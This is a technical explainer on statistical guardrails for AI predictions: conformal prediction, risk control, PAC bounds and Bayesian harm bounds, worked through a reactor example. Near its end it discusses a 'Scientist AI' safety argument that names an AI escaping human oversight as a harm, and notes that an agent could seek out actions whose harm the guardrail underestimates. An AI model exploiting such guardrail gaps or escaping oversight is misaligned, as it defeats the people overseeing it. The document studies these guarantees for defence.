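The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the engineers also know the loss on the new run. They could then choose the smallest margin that keeps the average loss over all 1,001 runs at or below α. Because the runs are exchangeable, the new run's expected loss at that margin would be at most α. The engineers don't actually know the new loss, so the formula uses the worst possible value, B. This can only widen the margin, and a wider margin never increases the loss.

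The guarantee bounds harm in the same way coverage did. If the guardrail releases a run only when its upper limit is at or below 180 °C, a released run's peak exceeds 180 °C by no more than it exceeds the upper limit. The average overshoot per proposal is therefore at most 0.2 °C, counting blocked runs as zero and capping each overshoot at 20 °C. The upper limit for the proposed setting is 178.6 °C, so this guardrail releases a run that the 99% prediction set blocked.

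Whether that is an improvement depends on the loss. With the smaller margin, about 4% of runs exceed their upper limit, mostly by a few degrees, compared with 1% before. An average overshoot of 0.2 °C is also compatible with an overshoot of 20 °C in one run out of 100, and the cap counts 60 °C as no worse than 20 °C. (Tail-risk measures, which average only the worst outcomes, address the first problem.)

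Conformal risk control requires exchangeable runs, a bounded loss that never rises as λ increases, and a most cautious setting at which every loss is at most α. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. For independent runs and losses without sudden jumps, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the method is not much more cautious than it needs to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, allowing it to miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

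The guarantee assumes that more caution never increases the loss, but this can fail in practice. A stricter guardrail might abort more runs halfway, and an aborted run can itself be dangerous. The expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the engineers chose. They can restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a stability condition on the algorithm can replace the assumption.

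### PAC bounds on harm

A plant that calibrates once will want the expected loss bounded for its own calibration set. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a procedure for this:

1. For each setting λ, compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss, one that is too low with probability at most δ.
2. Choose the smallest λ for which this bound is below α there and at every more cautious setting.

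With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss at the chosen value of λ is at most α. The runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as future runs. The prediction sets must grow with λ, the loss must never increase as the sets grow, and some value of λ must have zero expected loss. As with the PAC margin, searching through many values of λ needs no correction.

The choice of confidence bound affects which limits can be certified. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the average calibration loss, so it cannot certify a 1% limit even if every calibration loss is zero. For yes/no losses, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound. For graded losses, they found that a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which adapts to how much the losses vary, worked best.

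Harm given release needs a different method because a stricter guardrail can make it worse. Suppose a threshold of 165 °C releases 100 runs, one of them harmful, and a threshold of 160 °C releases 50 runs including the same harmful one. The rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such cases by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test:

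1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, calculate a p-value, which is the probability of results at least this good if the true risk were above α (at its most favourable).
3. Certify the settings that pass, using a correction for multiple tests so that the probability of certifying any bad setting is at most δ.

The plant may then use any certified setting, including the one with the best yield on the same data. Dividing δ by the number of settings is a valid correction, but it makes each test harder to pass. The alternative is to fix an order in advance, test each setting at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

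To bound the rate of harm given release, the engineers count only the calibration runs that the guardrail would have released. Suppose a threshold of 163 °C would have released 400 of the 1,000 logged runs, none of them harmful. If the true rate of harm given release were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so the threshold passes at δ = 5%. A threshold of 158 °C that would have released 250 runs, also without harm, has a p-value of 8.1% and fails. It fails because fewer released runs provide less evidence, though the stricter guardrail may well be safer. A fixed testing order should therefore start with a setting that releases many runs, which the engineers can find using the training data.

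The guarantee can be very tight. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier that could decline to answer. They required it to reject at most 5% of familiar images, and its prediction sets to miss the true class on at most 1% of the images it accepted. With δ = 10%, the calibrated classifier exceeded at least one of these limits in 10% of random data splits, exactly the share that δ allows.

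### Why no wrapper can cover every situation

All of these bounds average over situations. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but never for patients under 25. Likewise, if 5% of the reactor's runs use a high feed rate, a wrapper could miss all of them and still have 90% marginal coverage by covering 94.7% of the other runs.

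Marginal coverage limits how widespread such failures can be. Colombo shows that, for any share s, at most a share s of situations can have an error rate above α/s, because a larger share would push the average above α. At α = 1%, for example, at most 5% of situations can have an error rate above 20%, by the same division as for released runs. But when s is as small as α, α/s reaches 100%, so the wrapper could still be wrong every time in 1% of situations. Colombo derives a tighter limit from the variance of coverage across situations, but if that variance is estimated from data, the proof requires a known limit on the estimation error, which a plant would rarely have.

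Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no wrapper can usefully guarantee coverage for every situation without assumptions about the distribution. If situations vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a sharper version of the result, in which each conceivable outcome must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α for every situation.

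To see why, choose any setting of the reactor and any absurd temperature, say 5,000 °C. Imagine a second reactor that behaves like the first except in a tiny region around that setting, where the peak is always 5,000 °C. If only one run in ten million falls in this region, 1,000 calibration runs will miss it with probability 99.99%. When they do, the data from the two reactors look the same, so the wrapper returns the same set for the chosen setting. For the second reactor, the guarantee requires the set to include 5,000 °C with probability at least 1 − α. The set for the first reactor must therefore include it with nearly the same probability, and the difference goes to zero as the region shrinks. The same argument applies to every other temperature.

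The proof assumes that situations never repeat exactly. A plant with only twelve standard recipes could calibrate each one separately. Engineers can also assume that nearby settings behave alike, which rules out the second reactor, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption about the chemistry.

One compromise is to require coverage for every group of situations that makes up at least, say, 5% of runs. An ordinary wrapper achieves this if its overall error rate is 5% of the target for each group, by the same division as before. Barber and colleagues prove that, when situations vary continuously, no distribution-free method can do essentially better if it must cover every possible group of that size. For a 1% error rate in every such group, the plant again needs α = 0.05% and at least 1,999 calibration runs.

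### Guarantees for chosen groups

Engineers can guarantee much more if they name the groups in advance. They can divide the runs by feed rate and calculate a separate cutoff for each group from its own runs. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest cutoff among the groups that a new run belongs to, with a slight adjustment. Separate cutoffs require more data, because a finite 99% prediction set needs at least 99 calibration runs from each group. If only 50 of the 1,000 calibration runs had a high feed rate, that group's prediction set would be infinite, and the guardrail would block every high-feed run until the plant had about 1,980 calibration runs in total. This is inconvenient but justified, since 50 runs are too few to support a 1% error rate.

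Groups can also depend on the outcome. Vovk showed that a modified conformal method can guarantee coverage for each label, or category of outcome, even though exact coverage for each situation is usually impossible. Calibrating only on harmful cases applies this method to the label "harmful". Released runs also form a group, provided the engineers fix the release rule before looking at the calibration data.

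When groups are too small to calibrate separately, *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) proposes limiting a weighted average of the groups' risks, with weights chosen by the user. The method multiplies each calibration loss by its group's weight divided by the group's frequency, then applies conformal risk control. If high-feed and ordinary runs each get a weight of one half, the method multiplies losses on high-feed runs by ten and losses on ordinary runs by about one half, so the two groups' risks count equally even though high-feed runs are rare.

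This guarantee is weaker than one for each group. If the average of two equally weighted risks is at most 1%, the risk for high-feed runs alone can still be 2%. The larger weights also raise the maximum loss B. In this example, the correction B/(n + 1) is about 1.05% with 1,000 runs, slightly more than a 1% target allows. The plant would do better to calibrate the high-feed runs separately at 2%, which takes only 49 of them. The method is intended for problems with many groups, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene, where some kinds of object are rare. Combes and colleagues found it highly conservative on two sets of images. Their proof treats the group frequencies as known, but in practice users estimate them from the training data.

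### When acting on prediction sets loses nothing

A prediction set doesn't show whether 178 °C is likely or barely possible, so a planner with the full probabilities might choose better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) identifies a kind of decision-maker who loses nothing by having only the set.

For each situation, this decision-maker chooses an action and a lower bound on its utility. The bound must hold with probability 1 − α, averaged over situations, and the decision-maker makes the average bound as high as possible. The corresponding measure in finance is value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best achievable average bound is the same whether the decision-maker knows the full distribution or uses only well-designed prediction sets, choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set.

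The main step is to build prediction sets from the best possible policy and its floors. The set for each situation contains every outcome for which the policy's action reaches its floor. The policy reaches its floor with probability at least 1 − α, so the sets have at least that coverage. Within each set, the action's worst case is no lower than the floor, so a decision-maker who sees only the set can secure at least the floor.

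Suppose the reactor's proposed setting is worth 10 if the vessel stays at or below 180 °C and 0 otherwise, while a reduced feed rate is always safe and worth 6. If the prediction set ends at 178 °C, the worst case for the proposed setting is 10, so the plant uses it. If the set extends to 182 °C, the worst case is 0, so the plant reduces the feed. This is the guardrail rule from the beginning of the section with a fallback action added.

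The theorem requires sets designed around the utilities, which can differ from those an ordinary score produces. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, risk-averse calibration, builds these sets from a model's estimated probabilities and adjusts a single number on calibration data to guarantee coverage. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a choice of no action, antibiotics, quarantine or more tests. A policy that maximised expected utility using calibrated probabilities chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-averse calibration with α = 2% reduced this to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

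Someone who wants the highest average utility should still use calibrated probabilities. A floor is also a poor goal when the worst outcomes differ greatly, because it does not measure how bad the outcomes are in the remaining share α of cases. For example, a policy that spoils 1% of batches can have the same floor as one that destroys the vessel in 1% of runs.

Kiyani and colleagues don't address what happens when the stated utilities are wrong. They also leave guarantees for particular groups, labels and actions to future work, although they expect most of their results to extend to these cases. Without a guarantee for each action, the decision-maker can fall below its floor mostly when it chooses to run the reactor, and the 1% can again become 20%.

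## What calibration adds to a Bayesian predictor

A wrapper treats the predictor as a black box, so it ignores the theories inside a Bayesian predictor, each of which has a weight and its own estimate of harm. The guardrail in the opening example used only the weighted average of these estimates, about 4.5%. But if the side-reaction theory, which has a weight of 1/9, is correct, the true probability of harm is 40%. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues replace the average with an upper bound that is meant to hold whichever theory is true.

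### Acting on a cautious theory

The simplest result assumes independent observations from a single distribution. The predictor multiplies each theory's posterior weight by that theory's estimate of the probability of harm, then selects the theory with the largest product. Once there is enough data, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob from 1949. If the true theory has positive prior weight and no two theories are the same distribution, the true theory's posterior weight tends to 1, so from some point on it outweighs every other theory. The selected theory's posterior weight times its estimate of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the selected theory's weight is then no larger than the true theory's, its estimate of harm must be at least as large.

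In the example, the products are about 0.09% for the smooth theory and 4.4% for the side reaction, so the guardrail uses the side-reaction theory's estimate of 40%. But the result does not specify how much data is enough. If the side reaction takes ten extra bits to describe, its product is 0.04%, which is below the smooth theory's 0.1%. The guardrail then uses the smooth theory's estimate of 0.1%, which is 400 times too low if the side reaction is real.

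More data corrects this, but how quickly depends on where the data come from. Each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's weight to a rival's, on average, by the relative entropy between their predictions. Suppose each run at a fairly high feed rate contributes 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten bits are 6.9 nats, so it takes about 690 such runs to make up for the prior. Runs at low feed rates, where the theories agree, contribute nothing.

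Reactor runs are also rarely independent, because operators choose each setting in light of earlier results. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the truth's posterior weight rarely falls far. Let w be that weight. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p\*(z)/p̄(z), where p\* is the probability of z under the true theory and p̄ is the weighted average over all theories. The observation therefore multiplies 1/w by p̄(z)/p\*(z). Since z comes from the true theory, the expected value of this factor is

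Σ p\*(z) × p̄(z)/p\*(z) = Σ p̄(z) ≤ 1

where the sum includes every z that is possible under the true theory. So 1/w never rises on average, whatever has happened before, which makes it a supermartingale. It behaves like the price of a share on which no investor can expect a profit. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it, wait for that moment to sell, and expect to gain. Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times,

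posterior weight of the truth ≥ δ × prior weight of the truth.

A true theory with a prior weight of 1/9, for example, has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1/180.

This gives an upper bound on harm if we take the largest product of weight and harm estimate and divide it by δ times the truth's prior weight. In the example, however, the result is 800%. Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives a much more useful bound:

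1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept.

If κ is below δ times the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

at every time and for every action. The combined weight in step 2 never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a weight of at least κ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth never falls below κ, so its own estimate is always among those in step 3.

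The difficulty is that κ must be very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, κ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A false theory then stays in the set until its weight is roughly 20,000 times smaller than the combined weight of the theories above it. If the prior halves a theory's weight for each bit of description, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰, so κ must be below 4 × 10⁻³². Nobody can be sure that a given κ is small enough, because the length of the true theory is unknown.

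With such a low cutoff, a simple theory that no observation contradicts could block a harmless action forever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to the system.

A low cutoff does help with faulty measurements. Suppose harm means that the vessel exceeds 180 °C in one theory, and that the thermometer records more than 180 °C in another. While the thermometer works, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays constant and a small enough κ keeps both. The guardrail can then block an action that would both overheat the vessel and disable the thermometer. A wrapper calibrated on the thermometer's readings cannot distinguish these two meanings of harm.

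### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes/no features. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and the agent updates its posterior after each reward.

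The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with high expected rewards. If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm.

Each guardrail blocks the arms whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold. The researchers compared four ways of making the estimate, over 10,000 episodes:

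| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | From the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 10% |
| Posterior average | Weighted average of all theories | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Independent-data bound | From the theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
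| Plausible-set bound | Highest among the theories kept | Few deaths and little reward when κ is near 0, frequent deaths when κ is near 1 |

A 10% threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of agents would die within 25 steps.

For intermediate values of κ, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The values of κ that satisfy the theorem at δ = 0.05 are so cautious that the guardrail blocked almost every action. The independent-data bound was similarly cautious, although neither of its main assumptions held, because the agent's choices depended on earlier rewards and some lists produced identical rewards for the ten arms.

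The researchers also measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees this with probability at least 1 − κ/(prior weight of the truth), which is about 49% at κ = 0.0005 and drops to zero just below κ = 0.001. For larger κ, the measured frequency was well above the guarantee. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large κ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall frequency was high because the bound was right about the less dangerous actions, so the average hid the failures on more dangerous ones, as marginal coverage can.

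In this experiment, the true theory was always on the list, and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. The results therefore measure what the agent loses by being cautious under ideal conditions, and are no evidence of what happens when the true theory is missing.

### What each guarantee assumes

The plausible-set bound covers every action at every time, including actions chosen based on earlier data. How can a Bayesian predictor do this when no wrapper can usefully guarantee coverage for every situation without assumptions about the distribution?

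The difference is the prior. The second reactor behaves like the first except in a tiny region where the peak is always 5,000 °C. If a theory describing this reactor is on the list with enough weight, the guardrail must treat harm as certain in that region, and no run elsewhere will change this. If the theory is not on the list, the guardrail can allow settings there, but the guarantee depends on that theory being rightly left out. The Bayesian bound is useful for individual actions only to the extent that the prior rules out such reactors.

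Leaving out the true theory can also make the posterior unstable. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only two theories are that heads comes up 60% of the time and that it comes up 40% of the time. The theories fit equally well on average, so the logarithm of the ratio of their weights follows a random walk. Each theory's weight therefore comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often, even though both theories are false.

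Conformal prediction doesn't need a true theory. Suppose the feedstock contains an impurity that no theory includes, and its level varies at random from drum to drum. The impurity increases the errors on the calibration runs, so the wrapper sets a wider margin and still achieves the guaranteed coverage on new runs. The Bayesian guardrail, however, may have no plausible theory that predicts the hottest runs.

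Deposits that slowly build up in the cooling jacket violate exchangeability, so the conformal wrapper loses its guarantee. A Bayesian predictor that models the deposits can follow the change, and its bound remains valid throughout. Even without deposits, the wrapper's guarantee holds only on average across runs.

### Using the posterior inside a wrapper

A conformal wrapper can use the posterior to shape its prediction sets while relying only on exchangeability for coverage. For example, split conformal prediction can use the negative of the predictive density at the measured temperature as its score. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) showed how to use the posterior in full conformal prediction without retraining the model for every possible outcome.

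Their method reweights theories instead. Suppose the plant has 5,000 logged runs and 4,000 theories drawn at random from the posterior. To test whether 172 °C is a possible peak for the new setting, the algorithm weights each theory in proportion to the density it assigns to 172 °C. The weighted theories approximate the posterior after adding a run with that peak to the data. The algorithm then uses these weights to average the theories' densities for every run, including the hypothetical one, and rejects 172 °C if the hypothetical run ranks among the least probable. For each proposed setting, the algorithm reweights the theories 1,600 times instead of retraining 1,600 times. Using a finite sample of theories and a grid of temperatures introduces a small error.

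Fong and Holmes also apply the method to grouped data. For example, several plants could share one Bayesian model, so that predictions for a new plant draw on data from the others. The algorithm would still rank each run only against runs from the same plant. This gives a coverage guarantee for each plant if its own runs are exchangeable. Sharing a model doesn't reduce the number of calibration runs each plant needs.

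Calibration can correct the low coverage caused by a poor prior. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, using 50 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 80%. With a reasonable prior, the Bayesian intervals contained 78.5% of outcomes. With a prior that strongly favoured very small noise, they contained only 49.2%. Calibration raised coverage under the second prior to 80.0% and increased the average interval width from 1.00 to 1.87.

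Fong and Holmes suggest comparing Bayesian and conformal intervals as an informal check on the model. Here, the gap between them would have revealed the bad prior immediately. Bayesian predictors can also be too cautious. Wu and colleagues found that uncalibrated Bayesian sets with an 80% target covered 98.9% of cases in a breast cancer data set.

The Bayesian score brought no clear benefit on the diabetes data. Ordinary split conformal prediction gave slightly narrower intervals, with a width of 1.81 and 78.8% coverage. The results also don't support the PAC guarantee that Wu and colleagues were aiming for, with α and δ both at 20%. With their calibration sets of about 77 patients, the exact binomial method gives average coverage of about 85%, not 80%.

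When simulated outcomes fell into two separate clusters, sets based on the posterior density had an average size of 2.07, compared with 4.82 for sets that had to be a single interval. The reactor's two theories can also predict two separate clusters. The guardrail still blocks the setting if one cluster lies above 180 °C, but the operator can see that the danger comes from a separate mechanism rather than general imprecision.

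One-sided calibration also works with a quantile of the Bayesian prediction. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) calibrates each end of an interval separately, so a plant could allow 1% of runs above the interval and 9% below it. The paper recommends signed scores because they let calibration lower the upper limit if the predictor was too cautious. If negative scores are replaced with zero, calibration can raise the limit but not lower it.

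### Recalibrating probabilities of harm

Many guardrails estimate the probability of harm directly, without predicting a temperature. Engineers can check such an estimate only across a group of runs with similar estimates, not on a single run.

Suppose the network's estimate was below 0.5% for 300 calibration runs, none of which overheated. With δ = 5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the true rate of harm in this group is 1.0%. The recalibrated guardrail therefore uses 1.0% for every new run in the group, even if the network's estimate is 0.1%. Certifying a rate of 0.1% would require 2,995 runs in the group, all without harm. The engineers have to fix the groups in advance and divide δ among them. Each bound applies only to the average run in its group.

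Calibration can also set κ in the plausible-set guardrail. Lowering κ never removes a theory, so it never lowers the estimate of harm or releases an additional run. The earlier methods for risk control require this property of a tunable parameter. The engineers can choose the largest κ for which the upper confidence bound on the rate of "released and harmful" runs is below α, both at that value and at every smaller one. They no longer have to guess the prior weight of the true theory, and the bound holds even if that theory is not on the list. However, they lose the guarantee that holds for every action and time. They also need calibration data that include harmful runs. Without such runs, even κ = 1, which keeps only the most probable theory, may meet this condition.

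### When a neural network approximates the posterior

A neural network that approximates the posterior can invalidate the plausible-set bound. If it assigns the side-reaction theory a weight of one in a million when the correct value is 1/9, the guardrail may drop the theory that matters most. The bound also requires searching for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action, and Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training networks to sample cautious theories, but this does not guarantee that the sample contains the right one.

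The conformal coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the approximation, but it holds only on average. *Trustworthy scientific inference with generative models* (2025) points out that a learned posterior with acceptable average coverage may cover far too little in some regions and far too much in others, and that conformal corrections do not guarantee coverage everywhere.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, offer another kind of guarantee for approximate posteriors. They apply to a distribution Q over predictors, which may be the true posterior, a neural approximation or something else entirely. Suppose each theory acts as a guardrail, and count an error whenever it releases a run that overheats. Let r̂ be the error rate on n independent runs, averaged over theories drawn from Q, and let r be the corresponding rate on future runs. With probability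 at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here P is a prior over theories that the engineers fixed before seeing the data, and KL(Q ‖ P) is the relative entropy, or divergence, between Q and P. The small kl is the same quantity for two yes/no events with probabilities r̂ and r. A simpler but looser version is

r ≤ r̂ + √([KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n)

Suppose the engineers have 10,000 runs, including some that overheated in a test vessel, and guardrails drawn from Q would have released none of the harmful ones. Let the divergence be 50 nats and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(4,000), or about 8.3, which makes the numerator 58.3. The square-root form gives a bound of √(58.3/20,000), or about 5.4%. The observed error rate r̂ is 0, so the left side of the tighter form is −ln(1 − r) and the bound is 1 − e^(−0.00583), or about 0.6%.

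The bound holds even if no theory is true, and the engineers can use the same runs to train Q and to calculate the bound. However, a larger divergence loosens the bound. If Q puts all its weight on a single theory, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that theory's prior weight, so 50 nats corresponds to a description of about 72 bits. For a large network, the divergence could be in the thousands of nats. At 10,000 nats, the tighter bound in this example would be 63%, even with no observed errors.

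A separate test set is often better. If the engineers train on 9,000 runs and test one fixed guardrail on the other 1,000 without observing an error, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.3%, half the PAC-Bayes figure. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a guardrail that draws a new theory at random for each decision. For a guardrail that follows the weighted majority of theories, the standard argument doubles the bound, because the majority can be wrong only when theories holding at least half the weight are wrong. Both the PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds cover the average run and require future runs to come from the same distribution.

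### Safety relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI. Its predictor is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. The training data distinguish established facts from claims that somebody made, and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold.

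The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much additional harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into bands by training loss. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because the harms in question require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training contains no signal that favours such errors. It acknowledges that neither number can be calculated directly in practice. A search for dangerous predictors could show that R is larger than claimed, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

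The theorem measures harm using the posterior's probabilities, not those of the real world. Suppose the posterior gives almost all its weight to the smooth theory while the real reactor has a side reaction. A network that reproduces this posterior perfectly may count as safe under the theorem even though the vessel overheats. The paper places honest errors caused by too little data or computation out of scope, and treats whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question.

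There are thus two gaps between the network's estimate and the world. The first is between the estimate and the exact posterior, and more computation should narrow it. The second is between the exact posterior and reality, and closing it requires more informative data and a true theory with positive prior weight. Calibration may address only the first gap. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025), for example, applies conformal methods to samples from a posterior and guarantees coverage of that posterior, whether or not the model describes any real process.

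Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin to account for the gap between the network's estimate and the posterior probability. If the estimate is within ε of the posterior for all but a small share of queries, a guardrail can subtract ε from its threshold. With a threshold of 1% and ε = 0.3 percentage points, it would release only actions with an estimate below 0.7%. They require a conservative threshold of this kind but do not provide a way to measure ε, and they leave an explicit estimator of the error to future work.

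### Can a wrapper supply the margin?

Conformal prediction can supply this margin if the engineers have something to compare the network with. Suppose they randomly sample 1,000 of the proposals the guardrail will face. For each one, a day-long computation gives a nearly exact posterior probability of harm. The score is the log-odds of harm from this computation minus the log-odds from the network, so a high score means the network underestimated the probability of harm.

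For α = 1%, the cutoff is the 991st smallest score. If that score is 0.9, the guardrail multiplies the network's odds of harm by e^0.9, or about 2.5. With a limit of 1%, an estimate of 0.3% becomes 0.73% and passes, while 0.5% becomes 1.2% and fails. On average, at most 1% of proposals will have a posterior probability of harm above the corrected estimate. These add at most 1 percentage point to the rate of runs that are both released and harmful. The other released proposals each have a posterior probability of harm within the 1% limit, so they add at most 1 more point. Under the posterior, the total rate is therefore at most 2%.

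This margin is only as reliable as the slow computation. If the network and the slow method both leave out the side-reaction theory, their estimates agree, the scores are close to zero, and the wrapper adds almost no margin. For the broad questions that a Scientist AI would have to answer, a nearly exact posterior may be impossible to compute with any amount of compute. The margin's guarantee also holds only on average over proposals, so it can fail if an agent seeks out actions whose harm the network underestimates.

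The engineers could instead compare the network with real outcomes, which closes both gaps and doesn't require a true theory. For the reactor, it is best to calibrate the predicted temperature rather than the probability of harm, since every run provides a measured error in degrees. Without such a measurement, they have to recalibrate groups of estimates against the frequency of harm, which takes thousands of cases for a limit of 0.1%. One harm the 2026 paper considers is an AI system escaping human oversight. Engineers cannot collect thousands of deployments in which this might have happened and count how often it did.

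A wrapper also does not constrain how errors are arranged, and their arrangement is central to the Scientist AI argument. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of comparable predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls the 1% illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. A wrapper with a 1% miss rate allows 10,000 wrong judgments per million, and its guarantee would still hold if all of them fell on those 100 users.

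## Calibrating predictions many steps ahead

So far, the reactor's network has predicted one number per run, the peak temperature. A planner usually needs a world model that predicts the whole run. Suppose the plant's new model takes the current temperature and control settings, predicts the temperature one minute later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next minute, until it has covered 50 minutes.

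Small errors can grow over many steps. If each step adds an error of 0.2 °C and increases the existing error by 5%, the model is off by 2.5 °C after 10 minutes and by about 42 °C after 50. If the cooling system instead pulls the temperature back towards its target, so that each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, the error never exceeds 2 °C. The one-step error is the same in both cases, so the engineers can't use it to work out how wide a margin they need at minute 50.

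### One run is one case

The plant has logs of 200 such runs, each with 50 predictions to check. These provide 200 calibration cases, not 10,000, because the individual errors are not exchangeable. A drum of impure feedstock can make all 50 predictions in a run too low, and errors tend to be larger at minute 50 than at minute 1, so shuffling the errors would change their joint probability. Whole runs can be exchangeable, which is why *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calibrates on complete trajectories.

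Pooling the minutes from all runs creates false confidence. If the engineers want an error rate of 0.2% per minute and have 10,000 pooled errors, the usual formula sets the threshold at the 9,981st smallest, which leaves 19 larger ones. All 19 could come from a single bad run, so the evidence for the 0.2% rate might rest on just one of the 200 runs.

Coverage of a typical minute also does not determine coverage of a whole run. If the margins contain the true temperature 90% of the time, 90% of runs stay within them throughout when all the misses fall in one run out of ten, but only 0.5% do when the misses occur independently (0.9⁵⁰).

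### Covering every step at once

The simplest way to cover a whole run is to use a union bound: the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step. To keep the total risk at 10% over 50 minutes, the engineers calibrate each minute separately at 10%/50 = 0.2%. A finite margin at that level requires at least 499 runs, so with the plant's 200 runs, every margin is infinite. With exactly 499 runs, the margin for each minute would be the largest error in any run at that minute.

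The alternative is to give each run a single score, its largest error over the 50 minutes. If this score is at or below the cutoff, every error in the run is too, so ordinary split conformal prediction covers all 50 minutes together. With 200 runs and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 181st smallest score. As before, nine runs are enough for a finite cutoff, but one in twenty calibration sets of that size gives coverage below 72%.

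This score produces the same margin at every minute, and the late errors determine its size. Suppose the cutoff is 14 °C but errors at minute 5 rarely exceed 2 °C. A plan that reaches 170 °C at minute 5 and then cools to 150 °C would fail the check because 170 plus 14 exceeds the 180 °C limit.

Cleaveland and colleagues fix this by weighting the errors before taking the maximum:

score = max(w₁ × error₁, …, w₅₀ × error₅₀)

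The margin at minute t is then the cutoff divided by wₜ, so a smaller weight gives a wider margin. If the weights are the inverse of the expected error, which is 1 °C at minute 5 and 6 °C at minute 50, a cutoff of 2.6 gives margins of 2.6 °C and 15.6 °C. The plan now passes at both times. The late margin is somewhat wider than before because the maximum, now taken over weighted errors, is more likely to come from an early minute.

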